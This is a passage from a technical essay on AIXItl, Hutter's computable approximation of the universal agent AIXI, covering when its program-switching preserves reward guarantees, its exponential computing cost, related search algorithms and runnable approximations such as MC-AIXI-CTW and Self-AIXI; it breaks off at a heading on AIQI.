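Hutter saw a related difficulty. In AIXItl, every program must be able to take over after actions that other programs chose. A program may steer the environment into situations it is specialised for, and a generally better program might then be unable to displace it. His example is also chess, where it is usually hard to continue a game that a different player began. Between games, a better player can take over without this disadvantage.

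He therefore expects no problem if the environment is factorisable, meaning that the agent's life divides into independent episodes, such as separate games. He thinks weaker forms of separation may also be enough.

This answers the worry that a specialised program keeps control for too long, because a better program gets another chance to take control at the start of each episode. In the two-cycle game, however, a program loses control too early, and independent episodes do not prevent this. Suppose the agent plays the game 100 times. With n games left, p1 claims n at the start of a game and p3 claims n/2. After A, p2 claims n/10, since it can collect 0.1 in this game and in each later one, while p1 and p3 claim 0. All these claims are valid. Separating the games confines each loss to one game, but AIXItl makes the same switch in every game, so it collects 10 in total, compared with 50 for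 p3 and 100 for p1.

### Claims that add up

The loss would disappear if AIXItl selected a program in cycle 1 and followed it from then on. Because the selected program is valid, the agent's expected reward under ξ would be at least the highest initial claim, again assuming that the timer does not interrupt the program. In the two-cycle game, this agent would collect 1. However, it could never switch to a program that becomes better later, and Hutter relies on such switches to make up for programs $p_i$ that fall short in later cycles.

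Switching is safe under a stricter condition on the claims. Whenever a program makes a claim, the claim must be at most the expected reward in the current cycle plus the expected value of the program's own next claim. The expectations are under ξ, given the action the program proposes. The condition must hold on every history, with the timer included.

The proof that AIXItl is then valid works backwards from the last cycle. In the last cycle there is no next claim, so the selected program's claim is at most the expected reward of its action, which AIXItl takes. In the cycle before, the selected program's claim is at most that cycle's expected reward plus the program's expected claim in the last cycle. AIXItl may switch programs in the last cycle, but only to one whose claim is at least as high, and AIXItl's expected reward there is at least that claim. The same step works for every earlier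 cycle, so from any history AIXItl's expected reward is at least the highest claim in the pool.

In the two-cycle game, only p1 violates the condition. It claims 1 in cycle 1, receives no reward, and then claims 0 in cycle 2. If it stored its earlier calculation on its work tape and claimed 1 again, AIXItl would keep following p1 and receive a reward of 1.

The programs $p_i$ satisfy the condition if they plan with the same finite list of environments in every cycle. Each claim then equals the reward that the best plan earns in the listed environments, and the next claims account for exactly what is left of that reward. But VA(p) does not require this of other programs, and a single admitted program that makes a high claim and later drops it can draw AIXItl away from a better course. A designer could have AIXItl search for proofs of the stricter condition instead of VA(p). This would give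 a guarantee about expected reward, but it would also exclude valid programs whose claims fall only because they lack time.

### Claims close to the optimum

Switching is also harmless, up to a small error, if after every history h the highest claim is within a small ε of the optimal value $V^{*}_{\xi}(h)$. Here all claims and values are divided by ξ(h), the probability that ξ assigns to the percepts in h.

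Because the selected program is valid, its action is the first step of a plan that is at most ε worse than the best plan. This remains true if AIXItl abandons the program in the next cycle, or if the timer stops it, because the good plan is still available to whichever program takes over. So a single action loses at most ε. The next action starts from a new history, where the same reasoning applies, and with n cycles left the losses add up to at most nε:

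$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\text{AIXI}tl}_{\xi}(h)\le n\,\varepsilon$$

If the agent has 1,000 cycles left, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.01, AIXItl's expected total reward is at most 10 below AIXI's. In the two-cycle game, the highest claim in cycle 1 equals the optimum, and AIXItl's first action loses nothing. In cycle 2 the highest claim is 0.1 and the optimum is 1, so ε has to be 0.9. The bound is then 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, which is more than the total reward available in the game. AIXItl actually loses 0.9, all from its second action.

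Without the division by ξ(h), values shrink as the history grows, until even a claim of 0 is within ε of the optimum. If the history has a probability of one millionth, an error of 0.00000001 in the original claim becomes an error of 0.01 after the division.

### In what sense AIXItl converges to AIXI

For an agent with a fixed lifetime, the bound of nε gives a precise meaning to Hutter's expectation that AIXItl converges to AIXI "in some sense". There are finitely many actions, percepts and cycles, so there are finitely many histories. On each history, the claims of the programs $p_i$ approach the optimal value as i grows. So for any ε, some $p_i$ makes claims within ε of the optimal value on every history. Once the limits are large enough to admit this program, the highest claim is at least as close, whatever other programs are in the pool. AIXItl's expected reward under ξ therefore approaches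 AIXI's.

This is compatible with the earlier observation that a higher limit can lower the reward. The extra program p1 lowered the reward because no program had a claim close to 1 in cycle 2. With a sufficiently good $p_i$ in the pool, AIXItl would have followed it once p1's claim dropped.

The argument does not extend to an unlimited number of cycles, because no single $p_i$ is guaranteed to be accurate on infinitely many histories. Even for a fixed lifetime, no general algorithm can calculate how large the limits must be for a given ε. If one could, AIXItl with those limits would be a computable agent within a known distance of the optimum, and Leike and Hutter proved that no such agent exists on some universal machines.

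If one action is strictly best, AIXItl's choice of action converges as the limits grow. AIXItl takes the best action once some valid claim for it exceeds the value of every other action, and still takes it at all higher limits. If two actions tie for best, AIXItl may keep switching between them as the limits grow, although the value lost by either choice goes to zero.

If AIXItl's actions always converged to AIXI's, one could compute AIXI's actions in the limit by running AIXItl with larger and larger limits, since it is computable for any fixed limits. Hutter still described AIXI as "only limit-computable" in 2012, but the 2015 result by Leike and Hutter rules out such a procedure for some versions of AIXI with an infinite horizon. In general, then, one should read Hutter's phrase as claiming at most convergence in value. That value is the optimum under ξ, so if ξ is a dogmatic prior, AIXItl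 approaches a dogmatic agent.

### Good policies that cannot justify their actions

The limits needed for convergence may be enormous. At lower limits, the theorem offers an advantage only over programs that justify their actions by claiming a high value for them. Hutter concedes that a program might find good actions in a reasonable time but take unreasonably long to justify them. He doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, any policy finds good actions completely separately from some kind of justification. But he adds that translating this justification into a reasonable estimate of the policy's value may be impossible, at least in a reasonable time.

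The deep Q-network (DQN), a program from 2013 to 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from screen images, fits this description well. It uses a neural network to estimate the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, so it chooses and evaluates in the same computation, as Hutter expected. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, DQN reached 75% of a human game tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. But according to the same thesis, there was no known guarantee that learning with such networks converges. DQN's estimates come from experience and can be too high, so they can't serve as claims. To enter AIXItl's pool, DQN would have to print a different number with a provable justification, or print 0.

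If a program supports its claim by simulating its own future in an environment program q, the simulation takes much longer than choosing an action. If each choice takes s steps and 1,000 cycles remain, one simulation takes at least 1,000 times s steps. The choice and the simulation must both fit into the t steps of a single cycle, so the program can spend less than a thousandth of its time on each choice. A program that uses all t steps to choose its action well has no time to simulate even one further cycle.

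Suppose such a program has a value of 0.8 but claims 0, while a crude planner has a value of 0.05 and claims 0.05. AIXItl follows the crude planner. Both programs meet the limits, and AIXItl ranks at least as high as both in the effective order.

The same restriction applies to Hutter's remark that if some Turing machine outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will do so too, in the same time up to a very large constant factor. Besides choosing superhuman actions, the machine would have to print claims close to its true value within the time limit, with a short proof that the claims are never too high. Even then, AIXItl could lose the benefit by switching between programs.

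### Valid programs without a short proof

Some programs that make only valid claims are still left out of the pool, because VA(p) either has no proof or has only proofs longer than l_P. Hutter lists this limitation but offers no response to it.

A valid program may have no proof of its validity. For example, suppose a program p acts sensibly and makes safe claims, but also spends a few steps in each cycle searching for a contradiction in AIXItl's axioms. If it ever finds one, it claims more than any possible value. If the axioms are consistent, p never finds a contradiction and is valid. But a proof of VA(p) for an unlimited number of cycles would also prove that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof.

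With a fixed lifetime, VA(p) becomes provable, but the proof may be very long. If p runs for 1,000 cycles and takes a billion steps in each, its search has at most a trillion steps. The obvious proof checks each step and confirms that none reveals a contradiction.

Excluding this p does not harm AIXItl, because a copy without the search would take the same actions, make the same claims and have a much shorter proof. The limitation matters if no program that acts equally well within the limits has a short proof. Stronger axioms would admit some of these programs, but they would still leave some cases unprovable. The designer would also have to trust the axioms, since a single false theorem VA(p) can let a program with inflated claims choose every action.

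## What AIXItl costs, and why no practical budget is enough

A computer can run AIXItl for any choice of its three limits, but the computing time grows exponentially with two of them, l and l_P. The table gives Hutter's bounds and an example, ignoring constant factors, with l = 100 bits, t = 1,000,000 steps and l_P = 1,000 bits.

| Cost | Order of magnitude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length of AIXItl's own program | $\log(l\cdot t\cdot l_P)$ | a fixed text plus 37 bits |
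| Computation before the first action | $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ | $10^{307}$ steps |
| Computation in each cycle | $2^l\cdot t$ | $10^{36}$ steps |

### Where the bounds come from

AIXItl's program is short. Only its three limits vary, and writing a number n in binary takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, so the limits in the example take 7, 20 and 10 bits. Running the program takes a lot of memory, though, because the agent keeps a work tape for every admitted program from one cycle to the next.

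Before its first action, AIXItl checks $2^{l_P}$ strings, each $l_P$ bits long and containing at most about $l_P$ formulas. For each formula that is not an axiom, the checker has to find two earlier formulas that imply it, one of the form "A" and one of the form "if A, then this formula". *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) shows that this search takes a number of steps proportional to the length of the proof, so checking one string takes about $l_P^2$ steps.

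In each cycle, AIXItl runs at most about $2^l$ programs for t steps each. It may run fewer, since it runs only programs with a proof of validity, but this requirement does not remove the exponential growth. For example, a 30-bit routine that always outputs a claimed value of 0 can be followed by any text that the routine ignores. All such programs are valid for the same reason, so AIXItl admits them if l_P is long enough for proofs that include their text. Each extra bit in l doubles their number. A designer could filter out these duplicates, but no general method can decide whether two programs behave the same way.

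### What a large computer could afford

With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, AIXItl needs about $1.3\times 10^{36}$ steps per cycle. A machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second would take about 40 billion years to choose one action, roughly three times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times faster could handle programs only 10 bits longer in the same time.

If the budget is instead fixed at $10^{27}$ steps per cycle, each cycle would keep the same machine busy for 32 years. With t = 1,000,000, this leaves room for $10^{21}$ programs, so l can be about 70 bits, which is fewer than nine letters of ordinary text. If all these programs were admitted, storing just one byte for each would take about $10^{21}$ bytes of memory.

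With the same $10^{27}$ steps, the setup could check proofs of up to about 77 bits. Since each proof contains the text of its program, a 70-bit program would leave 7 bits for the rest of the proof. Under any ordinary notation for proofs, AIXItl would admit no programs and so have none to choose from. A limit of 1,000 bits, or about two lines of text, is still short for a proof about Turing machines and ξ, yet the setup would then take $10^{307}$ steps.

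These figures depend on the encoding. On a universal machine with a large built-in library, 70 bits might be enough to select a strong chess program, and a proof system could include useful theorems about that program as axioms. But then the designer has already done most of the work by writing the library. Hutter similarly recommends giving practical systems special-purpose methods from the start. He thought a direct implementation of AIXItl possible "at best" for toy environments, and in 2012 he still described it as computationally intractable.

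### What grows, and what stays fixed

Three statements about AIXItl involve a limit, and each lets something different grow.

The agent runs the setup only once, so the setup becomes a negligible share of the total computation as the number of cycles k grows. Each cycle adds $2^l\cdot t$ steps. But Hutter points out that for any reasonable k, the setup is by far the larger part. With the limits in the example, the agent would have to act for about $10^{271}$ cycles before the computation in those cycles matched that of the setup.

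AIXItl's expected reward approaches AIXI's as l, t and l_P grow. Additional cycles do not have this effect. If the limits stay fixed, the pool contains the same programs after $10^{271}$ cycles as it did at the start, and no amount of experience adds another. (Nor can they make AIXItl asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, since no computable policy is.)

Hutter describes AIXItl as needing only a constant factor more time than the programs it competes with. That factor, $2^l$, is constant in that it does not depend on the history or the number of cycles, but it does depend on l. Raising l from 70 bits to 100 multiplies it by about a billion. AIXItl approaches AIXI only as l grows, and the factor then grows without bound, so no single choice of l gives both a fixed slowdown and convergence to AIXI. Hutter warns in his 2002 paper that the notation for "constant"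 can hide very large numbers, since even $10^{42}$ counts as a constant.

### Rivals with the same budget

Hutter's theorem about AIXItl holds for finite l and t, even values as small as l = 5 and t = 10. Its weakness at a finite budget is that it compares AIXItl, which uses about $2^l\cdot t$ steps per cycle, with agents that use only t.

Suppose that every agent may use $10^{27}$ steps per cycle. AIXItl has to divide this budget among its programs, so a larger l leaves less time for each:

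| Length limit l | Steps for each program |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | $10^{21}$ |
| 40 bits | $9\times 10^{14}$ |
| 60 bits | $9\times 10^{8}$ |
| 70 bits | $8\times 10^{5}$ |
| 80 bits | 800 |

A rival could use all $10^{27}$ steps to run one chess program a million bits long. This program exceeds the limits in every row, so the theorem does not imply that AIXItl ranks above it, even in the order that compares only claims. AIXItl would need $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ times as much computation to include programs of this length and running time, and a new rival could then use the larger budget too.

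Hutter's doubt that any agent could match all its rivals within the same t steps goes back to his first report on AIXI, where he based it on an analogy with prediction. A probability distribution is universal for a class if it gives every sequence at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any member of the class gives it. No computable distribution M is universal for all computable ones, because a rival can put all its probability on the sequence whose next symbol is always the one to which M gives the lower probability. M gives the first n symbols of this sequence a probability of at most $2^{-n}$, while the rival gives them a probability of 1. The rival needs only slightly more time than M, because it runs M and picks the less likely symbol.

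The analogy suggests that some extra computation is unavoidable. It does not show that the factor has to be as large as $2^l$.

### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published a general search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. Given a function g and a value x, the task is to find a y with g(y) = x. For example, if g multiplies two numbers, then finding y means factoring x. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a share of $2^{-\ell(p)}$ of the computing time. Whenever a program outputs a candidate y, the search calculates g(y) and stops if the result is x. The total time is at most

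$$2^{\ell(p)}\cdot\left(\text{running time of }p+\text{time to check its answer}\right)$$

for every program p that solves the problem. A solver of 30 bits that takes 1,000 steps, including the check, leads to a total of about $10^{12}$ steps. A solver of 60 bits with the same running time leads to about $10^{21}$.

The factor $2^{\ell(p)}$ depends on the length of the program that solves the problem, not on a limit the designer must set in advance. One could divide AIXItl's time the same way. With $10^{27}$ steps per cycle, a 20-bit program would get about $10^{21}$ steps and a 60-bit program about $10^{9}$ in the same run, so a single agent would cover all the rows of the table above. Long programs would still take as much computation as before.

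Levin search cannot replace AIXItl's selection by proofs, because Levin search needs a quick way to check each proposed solution. One division is enough to check a proposed factor of a number, but no quick calculation shows that an action has the highest expected reward under ξ. Hutter lists reinforcement learning among the problems that do not fit Levin's form.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

In the same 2002 paper, Hutter found a way to avoid the large factor for a different range of problems. His algorithm starts from a program or formal specification p* of a function, which may be very slow to calculate, and looks for faster programs that provably compute the same function. It divides its time among three processes:

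1. With 10% of the time, go through all proofs. Whenever one shows that a program p computes the same function as p* and that its running time on any input x is at most $t_p(x)$, put p and $t_p$ on a list.
2. With another 10%, calculate the time bounds on the list for the actual input x, sharing the time among them as in Levin search.
3. With the remaining 80%, run the program with the lowest time bound found so far. Start with a small number of steps and double it each time, switching to a better program when one appears.

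For every program p that has such a proof, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x)+d_p\cdot\left(\text{time to calculate }t_p(x)\right)+c_p$$

The factor is only 5 because the algorithm never runs more than one candidate program for long. Repeated doubling multiplies the running time by at most 4, and the third process gets 80% of the time, which gives 4/0.8 = 5. The exponential terms are in the constants, $d_p=40\cdot 2^{\ell(p)+\ell(t_p)}$ and $c_p$, which is about $80\,n^2\cdot 2^{n}$ for a proof of n bits. Neither depends on the input x. If the algorithm runs repeatedly, it can store the proofs it has found, so it spends the time $c_p$ only once.

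Hutter's example is the multiplication of two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ steps. If a much faster method exists and has a suitable proof, Hutter's algorithm will take at most about five times as long as that method for large enough n, even without being given the method. But if the proof has 1,000 bits, $c_p$ is about $10^{309}$ steps. The standard method takes fewer steps than that for all matrices with fewer than about $10^{103}$ rows.

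Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, claims a bound of order $n^2\cdot t_p(x)$, without the large constants, where n is the length of the proof. An exhaustive search for an n-bit proof takes about $n^2\cdot 2^n$ steps, so it fits within this bound only if $t_p(x)$ is around $2^n$ or larger. For a 1,000-bit proof, the problem itself must take about $10^{301}$ steps or more to solve.

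Hutter calls the fastest algorithm an elegant theoretical solution to the problem of the factor $2^l$, though with an even larger additive constant. It is hard to see how it solves the problem for an agent. The algorithm accepts a program only with a proof that it gives the same output as p* on every input, so someone has to specify the right output exactly. "Choose good actions within t steps" does not do this, because many policies fit it to different degrees. Hutter says the theorem does not help at all with "poorly specified problems".

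AIXI's action rule is exactly defined, but no program computes it, so Hutter's algorithm has no program to find. AIXItl with fixed limits is computable, and the algorithm also works for programs that read percepts and write actions cycle by cycle, so one could use it to speed up AIXItl. The result would be about as fast as the fastest program that provably takes the same action as AIXItl after every history. Nobody has shown that such a program avoids the factor $2^l$. The search would also reject any program that performed better than AIXItl, because a better program would act differently from AIXItl after some history.

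### An environment that opposes the agent

AIXItl is a deterministic, computable policy, so the environment that Lattimore and Hutter used against computable policies also works against AIXItl. The environment simulates AIXItl and gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action differs from AIXItl's, so AIXItl receives 0 in every cycle. Either "always L" or "always R" does better, because one of them differs from AIXItl's first action and so earns at least 1.

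So no deterministic, computable agent, whatever its budget, can earn at least as much as every rival in every computable environment. Random actions help only a little, because the environment can estimate how likely the agent is to take each of the two actions and reward only the less likely one. A randomised agent therefore earns about half of the possible reward at best.

An agent could still have the highest *average* reward over many environments, because the opposing environment is only one of them and has a limited weight. The opposing environment also has to do all of the agent's computation. To oppose AIXItl with the limits in the example, it would need $10^{307}$ steps before the first cycle and $10^{36}$ steps in each cycle. The argument therefore doesn't apply to an agent that only has to do well in environments that compute less than it does. It also doesn't affect the AIXItl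 theorem, which compares claims and would hold in the opposing environment too.

### Legg's limits on simple predictors

Lattimore and Hutter credit the idea behind this environment to Shane Legg. He used it in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) to ask whether a computable predictor could be both simple and universal, as Solomonoff's incomputable one is. Legg counts a sequence as learned if the predictor makes no errors after some point, however late, and he sets no limit on the predictor's time or memory.

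For every computable predictor p, there is a computable sequence that p gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by running p and printing the opposite of each prediction. This program is only a constant number of bits longer than p. This implies Legg's main theorem, which states that a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. If it were much shorter, the sequence it always gets wrong would be one of those it has to learn.

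Predictors of roughly this length exist. Legg constructs one that stores, in about n bits, the number of programs of up to n bits that generate infinite sequences. At each step it runs all programs of up to n bits until that many have printed enough symbols. It then uses one that agrees with the data to predict the next symbol. As the data grow, every program that eventually stops printing drops out, and the predictor settles on a correct one.

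Legg argues that his results extend to reinforcement learning, since an agent has to predict its rewards. In the example, AIXItl's program has a fixed text plus 37 bits for its limits. Raising l from 100 to 1,000,000 adds only about 13 bits to this program. The theorem therefore implies that there are always sequences not much more complex than the fixed text that AIXItl never learns to predict, even when it considers all policies of up to a million bits.

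These sequences are extremely slow to compute, and Legg shows that they must be. One short predictor can learn every sequence whose n-th symbol some program produces in fewer than $2^n$ steps, for all n from some point on, however long that program is. After n symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and follows the first that agrees with the data. After 50 symbols, its next prediction takes about $5\times 10^{30}$ steps. Legg's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a short program that copes with every reasonably fast environment, but the known programs of this kind, like AIXItl, take exponential computing time.

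A further theorem limits what can be proved about powerful predictors. Every consistent proof system has some limit m, which Legg estimates at around 1,000. If n is larger than m, the system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one and then print the predictor. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which contradicts the fact that a predictor this powerful has no short description. Legg concludes that beyond some point the development of very general predictors has to become mainly experimental. AIXItl, however, only needs a proof that a program never overstates its value, so a powerful predictor could enter its pool without anyone having proved how powerful it is.

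### Learning from few observations is not computing fast

If slow environments were the only difficulty, one could hope to remove the exponential factor by considering only fast ones. Encryption shows why this is unlikely to work. In Hutter's RSA example, AIXI learns to decrypt messages within a few cycles, because a short program can factor the public key and then decrypt. AIXItl has three ways to use the same regularity:

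- It can run the short program. If factoring takes longer than t steps, the timer stops the program and records a claim of 0.
- It can run a program that contains one of the two primes and decrypts quickly. For a key of 2,048 bits, each prime has about 1,024 bits, so l has to be larger than that, and the factor $2^l$ exceeds $10^{308}$.
- It can run a program that spreads the factoring over many cycles and claims 0 until it has finished. If the factoring takes $10^{30}$ steps and t is 1,000,000, this takes $10^{24}$ cycles, during which the key must not change.

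AIXItl could also find the factors during its setup, but Hutter accepts that no practical amount of setup time would be enough.

A variation shows the connection to the factor $2^l$ more directly. Suppose an environment uses a secret 100-bit key to generate bits that look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. For each possible key, there is a policy program that contains the key, uses it to predict the bits, and, as long as the key fits the history, claims the weight of its own environment times the remaining reward. All these programs are valid, and this is easy to prove. Each observed bit rules out about half of the remaining wrong keys, so after a little more than 100 cycles only the right one is likely to remain. With large enough limits, AIXItl has then in effect tried all $2^{100}$ keys and predicts almost perfectly,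 unless another valid program makes an even higher claim.

An agent that learned as much in computation time that grew only polynomially with l and t would break every cipher of this kind. Whether such an agent is possible depends on whether one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to calculate but hard to invert on typical outputs. Most of modern cryptography assumes that they exist, though nobody has proved it. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) restates a 1990 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Levin about universal extrapolation. In this task, one is given the output of a fast randomised program and must draw random bits that could have produced it, with nearly the right probabilities. This is possible in polynomial time if and only if one-way functions do not exist. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) adds that universal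 extrapolation is equivalent in difficulty to finding, for typical strings, the length of the shortest program that generates the string within a given time.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys such connections. According to the survey, learning problems that allow arbitrary efficient circuits or data sources are intractable if the usual cryptographic conjectures hold, while more restricted tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms. This evidence makes a small factor implausible for an agent that competes with *all* short and fast policies, but it does not show that the factor must be as large as $2^l$. A cleverer search might manage with, say, $2^{l/2}$.

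More data can replace some of the computation. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty et al., 2026) describes a learner and compares it to Levin search. An unknown but fast process generates a series of examples, a fixed rule from a known class labels them, and the learner has to predict the labels. Unlike an agent's environment, the process does not react to the predictions. The learner draws simulated series from a single universal simulator, which includes every fast process with a weight that depends on the length of that process's program. The learner runs in polynomial time if the class of rules is simple enough.

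In their general bound, ignoring constants, the error rate includes a term of about K/log(1 + N/T), where K measures how badly the simulator fits the process, N is the number of simulated series and T is the number of examples. For the universal simulator, K is at most roughly the length of the process's program. With K = 100 bits, the term falls below 10% only when N/T exceeds $2^{1000}$. So a learner that keeps N polynomial in T needs an exponential number of examples. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this trade-off between samples and accuracy is essentially tight for simulators in general.

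The learner would need far fewer examples if it could make the simulator continue the series seen so far instead of starting a new one each time. The share of errors would then be on the order of $\sqrt{d(1+K)/T}$, where d measures the flexibility of the class of rules. With d = 1 and K = 100, about 10,000 examples would bring it down to 10%. But continuing the series requires sampling from the simulator's predictions given the history, which Voitovych and colleagues show is computationally hard for the universal simulator if one-way functions exist.

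## Which guarantees survive in approximations that can be run

A runnable approximation of AIXI must replace the universal mixture ξ and the search through every possible future with methods that need less computation. AIXItl leaves both prediction and planning to policy programs and admits only those with a proof that they never overestimate their own expected reward, but the proof search alone takes more computation than any real computer can supply. Three later agents use different approaches. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces both ξ and the exhaustive search, and runs on an ordinary computer. Self-AIXI and AIQI are ideal agents like AIXI, but simplified versions of them can be run.

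### MC-AIXI-CTW

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presents the first practical agent built from the AIXI theory. The agent encodes actions and percepts as bits and predicts each bit of the next percept from the bits just before it. Its models are prediction suffix trees. A tree might branch on whether the latest bit was 1 and, if it was not, on the bit before it. At the end of each branch, the model counts the 0s and 1s that have followed those bits. It adds half a count to each total, so after three 1s and one 0 it predicts another 1 with probability 3.5/5 = 0.7.

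The agent averages over all trees up to a maximum depth D, with more weight on smaller trees. There are already 458,330 trees of depth 5 or less, and the experiments used depths of 32 to 96. Context tree weighting (CTW), a method for predicting binary sequences from 1995, calculates the average exactly without listing the trees. Each node n stores a probability for the bits that have passed through it:

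$$P(n)=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}(n)+\tfrac12\,P(n0)\,P(n1)$$

The first term covers trees that stop at n and use the counts stored there. The second covers trees that look one bit further back and treat its two possible values separately. A new bit changes only the nodes on one branch, so an update takes time proportional to D.

The agent plans with Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates futures by drawing percepts from its own mixture, and favours actions that have done well in earlier simulations or that it has seldom tried. Beyond the part of the tree it has already built, it chooses actions at random. In TicTacToe, with 9 actions, 19,683 possible observations and a horizon of 9 cycles, the agent simulated 2,500 sequences, while a full search would cover about $10^{47}$, nearly all of them impossible under the rules.

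### Scores on small problems

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine problems whose rules it had to learn. The table covers eight of them. Each score is an average over 5,000 cycles without random exploration, measured after the agent had the amount of experience shown.

| Problem | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Reward per cycle | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze of four cells, no useful observations | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
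| Cheese maze, where some cells look alike | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | not given |
| Tiger: listen at two doors, then open one | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Extended tiger: sit to listen, stand to open | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | not given |
| 4 × 4 grid, no useful observations | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| TicTacToe against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | not given |
| Rock-paper-scissors, biased opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
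| Kuhn poker, a game with three cards | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.056 |

Veness and colleagues describe the results as optimal or nearly so, but give a number for the optimum only in Kuhn poker (1/18). The other four optima can be calculated from the rules, assuming each game restarts after a goal or an opened door. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The best reply is to play scissors until it loses to rock, then play paper once, which earns an average of 1/4 per cycle. The Tiger score is above the optimum by luck, since an average over 5,000 cycles typically varies by about 0.14.

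The ninth problem, for which the optimum is unknown, was a version of Pacman with about $10^{60}$ states in which the agent sees only its surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

Most of these problems test prediction more than planning. A simpler planner, which only compares the average results of random futures after each first action, scored within 0.05 of the tree search on seven of the eight problems in the table. On the eighth, Extended Tiger, it scored −0.97.

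### What the theorems cover

The guarantees for MC-AIXI-CTW apply to environments in which the next percept depends only on a limited number of recent cycles, in a way that doesn't change over time. If the context-tree depth D is large enough, the total squared prediction error grows only logarithmically with the number of cycles. The agent's estimate of the value of any fixed policy also becomes accurate, with an error bound that grows with the cube of the planning horizon.

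A guarantee about reward needs two more assumptions. The environment must be ergodic, so that no mistake is permanent, and the agent must plan exactly over its whole lifetime. Its average reward then approaches the best possible as its lifetime grows. Tree search approaches exact planning only as the number of simulations goes to infinity. Veness and colleagues concede that their argument is not fully rigorous, because the theorem they use covers countable classes of models and their class is uncountable.

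The agent in the experiments planned only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, which undermines exploration. In the earlier example with actions L and R, trying R was worthwhile only with more than six cycles left, so a planner with a horizon of four would never try it. Veness and colleagues therefore added random actions. In TicTacToe, the agent still chose about 61% of its actions at random after half a million cycles of learning.

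The restriction to short memory excludes some very simple environments. Suppose R is the right action in every cycle whose number is prime, and L in all others. A short program generates this rule, so ξ soon predicts it, but an agent that sees only a fixed number of recent bits cannot tell whether the next cycle is prime. Veness and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound.

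Later work mostly enlarged the class of models. Veness and colleagues had suggested that trees could branch on arbitrary yes-or-no questions about the history instead of on its latest bits. *A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (Yang-Zhao, Wang and Ng, 2022) pursued this idea with logical descriptions of the history. The agent in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (2023) keeps a weighted set of such models and still plans by tree search. According to *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a person or another program can give this agent new features while it runs. The class can therefore grow, but the agent still depends on someone to supply a good model.

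### Self-AIXI

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, kept ξ and removed the search for the best later actions. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has a second mixture, ζ, over policies. It treats its own past actions as data and uses ζ to predict what it will do next. In each cycle it takes the action

$$a_k=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the expected reward under ξ if the agent takes a now and then acts as ζ predicts. The chosen action is at least as good as the average action that ζ predicts. ζ then learns from this action, so later estimates assume a better policy. AIXI repeats its whole search in every cycle, while Self-AIXI stores past improvements in ζ.

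Catt and colleagues prove that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value under ξ and AIXI's goes to zero if the true environment is in ξ's class, Self-AIXI's own policy is in ζ's class, and the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, the last condition means that the agent's shortfall from the optimum after the worst next action must be, on average, at most slightly larger than after the action it takes (about 1% larger with a discount of γ = 0.99). They conjecture that this condition holds except in exotic classes.

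In the earlier two-cycle game, B gives a reward of 0.5, while A leads to a choice between x, which gives 1, and z, which gives 0.1. Suppose ζ predicts that after A the agent would take x only 30% of the time. The estimated value of A is then 0.37, so the agent takes B. The prediction is wrong, because after A the agent would take x, which has the higher value. But even if the agent plays the game repeatedly, it never sees what it would do after A, so the wrong prediction can last forever. AIXI avoids this mistake because it assumes that it will take the best action later.

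Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, repaired the proof by changing the agent. Their version of Self-AIXI takes a random action with a small probability τ, so it sometimes takes A, follows it with x, and corrects ζ. They prove that its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible in every environment of the class, where ε depends on τ. The proof no longer requires the agent to be sensible off-policy, but the agent's policy must still be in ζ's class. AIXI itself has no such guarantee. Under the dogmatic prior, the original Self-AIXI would at best converge to a dogmatic agent, whereas the new version's random actions would eventually show it that the threat of hell is false.

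Catt and colleagues also tested a computable version on five of the earlier problems, with one run of 10,000 cycles on each. In the final 2,000 cycles, it scored 1.08 on the cheese maze and 0.5 on Tiger, while MC-AIXI-CTW scored −1.0 and −0.29. On the 4 × 4 grid it reached the optimum of 0.24, while MC-AIXI-CTW scored 0. The other two problems showed no significant difference. These results provide little evidence about whether an agent can do without planning, because the tested agent still used tree search with 500 simulations per action. It only replaced the random actions in the simulated futures with predictions of its own actions. Veness and colleagues had already tried this and found it helped in the cheese maze.

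### AIQI

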